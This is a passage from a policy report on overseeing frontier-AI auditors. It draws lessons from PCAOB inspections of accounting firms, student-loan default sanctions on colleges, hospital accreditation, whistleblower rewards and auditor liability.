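In the model, *V* for an individual auditor includes the prospect of a well-paid job at a developer, even if the audit firm has nothing to gain. A cooling-off period, such as the 12-month wait that California lawmakers proposed and then dropped, delays that reward and makes it less certain.

None of the studies described here measured the effect of a cooling-off period, so the case for one depends on this reasoning. A cooling-off period could worsen the shortage of auditors, because many people with the right skills will want to keep the option of working at a frontier developer, and some would refuse an auditing job that closed that option for a year. A common fund could pay them during the wait, which would cost little for a few dozen people. A waiting period for people moving from a developer to an auditor would keep out those who know best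 where to look, which is a reason to prefer Brundage and colleagues' milder rule, which only limits the role of recent employees.

The evidence for banning auditors from consulting is stronger. The New York garages earned only $11 to $27 for an emissions test, but most also did repairs and could earn far more from a loyal customer. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, about half of which was gross margin. A garage could also earn money by failing a car and then fixing it, but the driver was free to take the car elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the long-term repair business was worth much more than the immediate repair. An AI auditor that also sells advice, software or insurance is in a similar position, because the audit fee may be the smallest part of the income it would lose if the client left.

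Short and colleagues cite earlier research that found monitors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services to the companies they checked. The 2002 accounting reforms restricted the other services an audit firm may offer its audit clients, but still let the firm advise companies it does not audit. A similar rule for AI would let scarce experts continue to audit some developers and advise others.

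But in a market this small, a developer could use the rule to choose its own auditor. If only three firms could audit the developer, it could hire the two strictest as consultants, which would disqualify them and leave only the most lenient. An agency could prevent this by assigning the auditor first and letting the developer hire only the remaining firms as consultants.

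## Evidence on inspecting, sanctioning and governing auditors

Banning an auditor from selling other services removes one reason for leniency, but the auditor can still do careless work if nobody checks it. American accounting firms used to examine each other's quality controls, a system called peer review. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen published a favorable peer review by Deloitte. That summer Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies instead of leaving that to other firms.

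### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects an accounting firm every year if it audits at least 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. In 2024 the board expected to inspect 930 audits, according to a board member's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers, interview the team and check whether the team gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

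Unlike the backcheckers in Gujarat, they do not redo the audit. An inspector of AI auditors could use the same approach for questions that nobody can check by repeating a measurement, such as whether managers took a safety warning seriously. The inspector would ask whom the auditor interviewed and which documents it read.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) tests whether criticism from inspectors changes what auditors report about a company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an adverse opinion. Adverse opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. The PCAOB then told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal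 controls.

DeFond and Lennox used reports for 2010 to 2013 to examine how each audit firm's opinions changed after inspectors criticized its work. The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent if inspectors had found few deficiencies at its auditor (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent if they had found many (the 90th). The extra adverse opinions seem to have been deserved, because companies whose accounts contained material errors became more likely to receive one. Fees also rose at the largest audit firms, which suggests they did more work and didn't just become quicker to criticize.

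The study has no uninspected firms for comparison, because the PCAOB inspects every American firm that audits public companies. Foreign auditors with clients listed in the United States offer a better comparison, since some governments, including China's until recently, kept the inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' internal controls and more often warned that a client might not survive, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, and the difference appeared even in countries with their own audit regulator.

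One of those measures, the auditor's warning that a client may not survive, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared common measures with what inspectors found in individual audits. Audits with this warning were more likely to be deficient, perhaps because some auditors used it as a disclaimer. An AI auditor who fears an inspection might also add caveats to a report instead of running more tests. The increase in reported control weaknesses is therefore better evidence that inspections work.

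### When the inspector changes

The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and, as NTIA notes, approves its rules, standards and budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair that July. In January 2026 the SEC announced a successor, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, and three other new members (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*).

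Law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* reports that the board's 2026 budget fell 9 percent to $362 million, with a $6 million cut to inspections. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent. The new strategy directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This saves money but gives less priority to a careless audit that has not yet done harm. An AI inspector with the same priority might act only after a disaster.

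Other changes also reduce outside scrutiny. In June the board proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But not every change makes oversight more lenient. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) describes a plan to use accounting firms' own assessments to find risky clients, which Logothetis said could let the board inspect more audits. It depends on firms reporting their risks honestly. In November the board created five specialist units in its enforcement division (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

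The Big Four accounting firms' inspection results improved sharply over the same period. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion.

| Year of inspection | Big Four | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

These figures come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), by George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years. He calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent in 2025, and that such a large one-year drop had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits this is speculation. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant are both former Ernst & Young partners, and neither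 agency has said publicly whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

The PCAOB's staff see the figures as a continuing improvement in audit quality, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). Kramer's calculation shows that the change is unlikely to be due to luck, but it could still reflect better audits, softer inspections, or a change in which audits the inspectors picked, since they don't pick at random. Outsiders can't check because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections confidential. The board could help settle this by having a second team re-inspect some audits from both years without knowing the original findings.

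A low deficiency rate can also weaken an inspector by giving a reason to cut its staff. The board member who wrote the budget statement argued that if rising rates had justified more staff, falling rates should justify fewer. That is reasonable if audits improved, but if inspectors had become less strict, fewer staff would find even fewer problems, which would seem to justify another cut.

Frontier AI would have too few audits for a deficiency rate to mean much. With six audits a year, one additional deficient audit would raise the rate by 17 percentage points. But an inspector could review all six instead of a sample and publish its findings on each.

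### Cutting off colleges whose students default

A government can also bypass the auditor and look at what happens to the customers. In 1989 the federal government began testing colleges by their cohort default rate, then defined as the share of a college's borrowers who defaulted within two years of starting to repay. A college with a rate of 25 percent or more for three years in a row could lose access to student loans, and one above 40 percent in a single year could lose all federal aid. The limits were somewhat higher at first.

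Nearly 3,000 for-profit colleges had taken part in the aid programs before the rule. Sanctions began in September 1991, and more than 1,200 for-profit colleges received one within four years (Cellini, Darolia and Turner, 2018, draft of *Where Do Students Go when For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?*). All of the sanctioned colleges had an accreditor's approval. By comparison, the seven accreditors in GAO's 1990 study turned down 281 applications in five years.

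Some of the 1,200 may have kept their aid, because between 60 and 90 percent of sanctioned colleges appealed. The researchers could not see how the appeals ended before the 1996–97 academic year, but 95 percent of the sanctions threatened between 1997 and 2000 ended in a loss of aid.

*Where Do Students Go When For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?* (Cellini, Darolia and Turner, 2020) compares counties where for-profit colleges were sanctioned at different times. It counts students with Pell Grants, the main federal grant for people on low incomes. A sanctioned college lost 68 percent of these students. Local community colleges made up for 60 to 70 percent of the loss, and students there were less likely to default on their loans.

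*What Happens to Students When the Federal Government Sanctions Colleges?*, by Darolia, one of the three researchers, reports that the overall number of Pell Grant students in a county fell by only about 2 percent after a sanction. Unsanctioned for-profit competitors lost about 2 percent of their Pell Grant students, perhaps because the news damaged the reputation of the whole sector.

These results weaken the argument that the government must keep a bad college or accreditor going for the students' sake. But they apply mostly to people choosing a local college in the 1990s, and Darolia warns that some community colleges now have less room and less public money. The study also measured the effects of individual colleges losing aid, which is less disruptive than withdrawing recognition from an accreditor whose colleges enroll hundreds of thousands of students.

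### How colleges beat the measure

The default rate counted only borrowers who defaulted within the set period, so a college could lower its rate by delaying defaults. Borrowers in difficulty can ask for forbearance, which postpones their payments while interest accrues. GAO's *Student Loans* calculated that, for borrowers who began repaying in 1996, leaving out those who had postponed payments would have raised the number of colleges above the 25 percent limit from 352 to 533. Many of these borrowers may have had good reasons to postpone.

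Congress later lengthened the period to three years, partly to make manipulation harder. Some colleges then hired consultants to call borrowers who had fallen behind. GAO's *Federal Student Loans* (2018) examined nine of these firms, which served about 1,300 colleges, and found that five had encouraged forbearance over options that might have been better for the borrower. Three years of forbearance on a typical $30,000 debt added $6,742 in interest. Borrowers who spent a long time in forbearance defaulted more often in the fourth year, when a default no longer counted against the college.

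Some for-profit colleges also manipulated the identification numbers under which the government calculated their default rates, according to a 2012 letter that Cellini and colleagues quote. Between 2003 and 2013, only 27 colleges of any kind were sanctioned, and 23 of them kept their aid on appeal. Sanctions had become rarer partly because default rates fell steeply after the rule began and many of the worst colleges closed, but the test did not stop Corinthian or ITT.

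The government paused student loan payments for more than four years from 2020, which made accurate default data impossible to collect, as Kerr (2026) explains in *Five Things to Know About the Cohort Default Rate*. The latest official cohort default rate is 0.4 percent, while 9.3 million people are in default, according to The College Investor's *Cohort Default Rate Hits 0.4% For FY 2023, First Rise Since 2019* (2026).

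Nonpayment figures look much worse. The Department of Education's *Request Institutions Update and Maintain Default Management and Prevention Plans* (2026) reported that at more than 1,800 institutions, at least a quarter of borrowers were not paying. Turner's *The 500 colleges where former students aren't repaying their loans, and why* (2026) reported that many borrowers who were behind on their loans had attended for-profit colleges. Blake's *Default Rates Offer Warning for Colleges* (2026) cited experts who said hundreds of colleges could eventually lose federal aid. The test was useless for several years, but it may become powerful again.

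### An outcome test for AI

An outcome test works best when the harm is common enough to count and someone other than the company counts it. Insured losses partly meet these conditions, because an insurer has to establish what happened before it pays. Data on these losses could show which AI customer-service agents most often give away refunds or leak data. But the data would leave out uninsured companies and harm that no policy covers, and a disputed claim may take years to settle.

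Incident reports could cover more kinds of harm, including harm to people who don't use the model. A 2025 California law already requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than a careless one, and a popular model will have more incidents than one few people use. A fair comparison between companies would need to adjust for how much their models are used and give credit for thorough monitoring.

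Neither measure works well for disasters, because a regulator would have to wait far too long for reliable statistics. Suppose six developers, all with the same risk, go five years without a disaster. Even if each developer had nearly a 10 percent chance of a disaster every year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in those 30 developer-years.

Outcomes may be more useful for judging auditors than for judging developers. An insurer could compare later losses from the AI agents each auditor passed, much as Becker and Milbourn judged credit ratings by later defaults. Companies would still have reasons to hide losses, and could do so by settling complaints quietly, blaming the user or relaunching a troubled agent under a new name. Experience with student loans suggests counting losses for several years and tracking them by owner as well as by product.

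### Private accreditors and state inspectors

American hospitals allow a comparison between private auditors and public inspectors, because a hospital can qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, through either a private accreditor or a state inspection. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, was founded by associations of hospitals and doctors, so it began as a self-created accreditor.

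*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) used the records of more than four million Medicare patients to compare about 3,300 accredited hospitals with about 1,100 that state agencies had reviewed.

| | Privately accredited | State reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
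| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Patients at accredited hospitals were readmitted slightly less often, but they rated their hospitals slightly lower than patients at state-reviewed hospitals did. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with other private accreditors.

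The study gives no reason to think private accreditation leads to worse care, and little reason to pay extra for it. But hospitals chose their type of review, and the two groups differed in size and location, which statistical adjustments can only partly correct. Both groups also had to meet federal requirements. The study measured patient outcomes and did not test whether either kind of reviewer missed violations, so it can't show which would be quicker to fail a dangerous hospital.

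### Who sits on the board

There is little good evidence on whether public board members make an approving body stricter. ACICS had some public members and was lenient, while INPO, run mostly by utility executives, was strict. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a few public members matter less than what most of the board would lose if the body approved an organization that should have failed.

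The PCAOB uses a stronger version of the idea. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants, which keeps expertise on the board without giving the profession a majority. The rule doesn't protect the board from the SEC, though, and Kramer's doubts concern the SEC as much as the accountants. An AI board would need fixed terms and reliable funding as well as limits on the number of members from industry.

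### Publishing reports and protecting those who speak up

Publishing inspection findings may help if readers can act on them. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* reports that companies sold new shares at a larger discount to the market price when they used a small auditor that the PCAOB had found deficient. That discount gives a company a financial reason to prefer a better auditor. The link could partly reflect other weaknesses in the companies that hire poor auditors.

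Many clients seem to take less notice of inspection reports. DeFond and Lennox cite research in which American auditors did not lose significant market share after unfavorable reports, and interviews in which auditors claimed clients had little interest in the details. The same interviews suggest that inspections also influence auditors because bad results hurt the pay and promotion prospects of the people responsible. INPO never published its grades but showed them to the nuclear industry's chief executives. A confidential report can therefore work if it reaches someone who can reward or punish the company. California's audit law does not guarantee that, since the report goes only to the company that paid for it.

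Employees can reveal what an auditor misses. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases and auditors 10 percent. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap suggests that rewards may matter as well as protection from dismissal, although industries differ in other ways too.

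AI developers rarely defraud the government in a way that would produce such a reward, so a law would probably have to create one. That law should protect employees who talk to the auditor, which the Illinois act does not clearly do. It should also cover the audit firm's own staff, who may be the only people to see a manager soften a finding. A reward could encourage some weak or malicious complaints. None of this evidence comes from AI companies.

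### Lawsuits and smaller penalties

Liability for a false pass raises *L*, the loss an auditor suffers in the earlier model if someone discovers its leniency. Whether this improves audits depends on who can sue. ACICS feared lawsuits from the colleges it sanctioned much more than lawsuits from their students, so the threat of litigation made it more lenient. A sensible rule for AI would protect auditors from developers' lawsuits over honest negative reports, while letting people sue if they are injured because an auditor negligently passed a system.

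An audit firm with $10 million cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so raising its potential liability from $100 million to $1 billion adds little to what it can lose. The higher liability might still drive capable firms out of a market that already has too few. Compulsory insurance would help to pay victims, and an insurer might check the auditor's work. These arguments are mostly theoretical, because there is no comparable evidence on how AI auditors respond to liability.

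Smaller penalties are easier to impose than the loss of a license. Under the default-rate rule, a college could lose access to loans without losing its grants, whereas ending ACICS's recognition threatened hundreds of colleges at once. A regulator dissatisfied with an AI auditor could first publish its criticism, then have a second auditor repeat some of the work, and then bar the original auditor from taking new clients.

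Gradual sanctions may also reduce cheating around a single cutoff. If a default rate of 24.9 percent is safe and 25 percent can end a college's access to student loans, the college has a strong reason to put one more borrower into forbearance. But more steps also create more chances to stall, and ACICS survived for a long time by promising improvements. A fixed deadline for each step would limit stalling. No study described here compares gradual sanctions with a single severe one.

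### Making AI auditing a profession

Several proposals aim to improve auditors before they need to be sanctioned. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 people who work on AI auditing, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit or certify them.

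Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks, since someone who can audit a bank's lending software may know little about social media. They warn that certification is not a "silver bullet". Some interviewees thought common standards would make audits more consistent, while others feared that standards would limit what auditors look at. With only fifteen interviews, we can't tell how common these views are, or whether certified auditors do better work.

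The paper also recommends that training show how audits serve clients' business priorities as well as accountability. Auditors trained this way may persuade more companies to buy audits that no law requires. But the training also teaches auditors to think about what the client wants, which may make it harder for them to deliver a report that delays a profitable product.

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also starts by developing the auditing profession. It proposes a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. It treats these as groundwork for possible certification or registration of auditors, and announces an £11 million fund for new auditing methods. Starting with skills is sensible when there is no agreement on what a qualified AI auditor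 should know, but a voluntary code doesn't give anyone the power to remove a bad auditor.

If auditors fund and run the body that certifies them, it will be a self-created accreditor. They might still want a strict code, because one firm's bad audit can damage trust in all of them. But they would also want cheap inspections and light penalties, and they might hesitate to expel a large firm that pays much of the body's budget. Accountants had a professional body, an ethics code and licensing exams long before Enron, and they still gave Andersen a favorable review.

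In 2002, Congress gave the PCAOB the power to set standards for public-company audits, inspect them and punish audit firms. Congress left the accountants' professional body to train accountants and look after the wider profession. Some people who responded to NTIA's consultation wanted a similar board for AI that would also train auditors. Training is better left to the profession, because a board that had trained auditors might be slow to admit that it had trained them badly.
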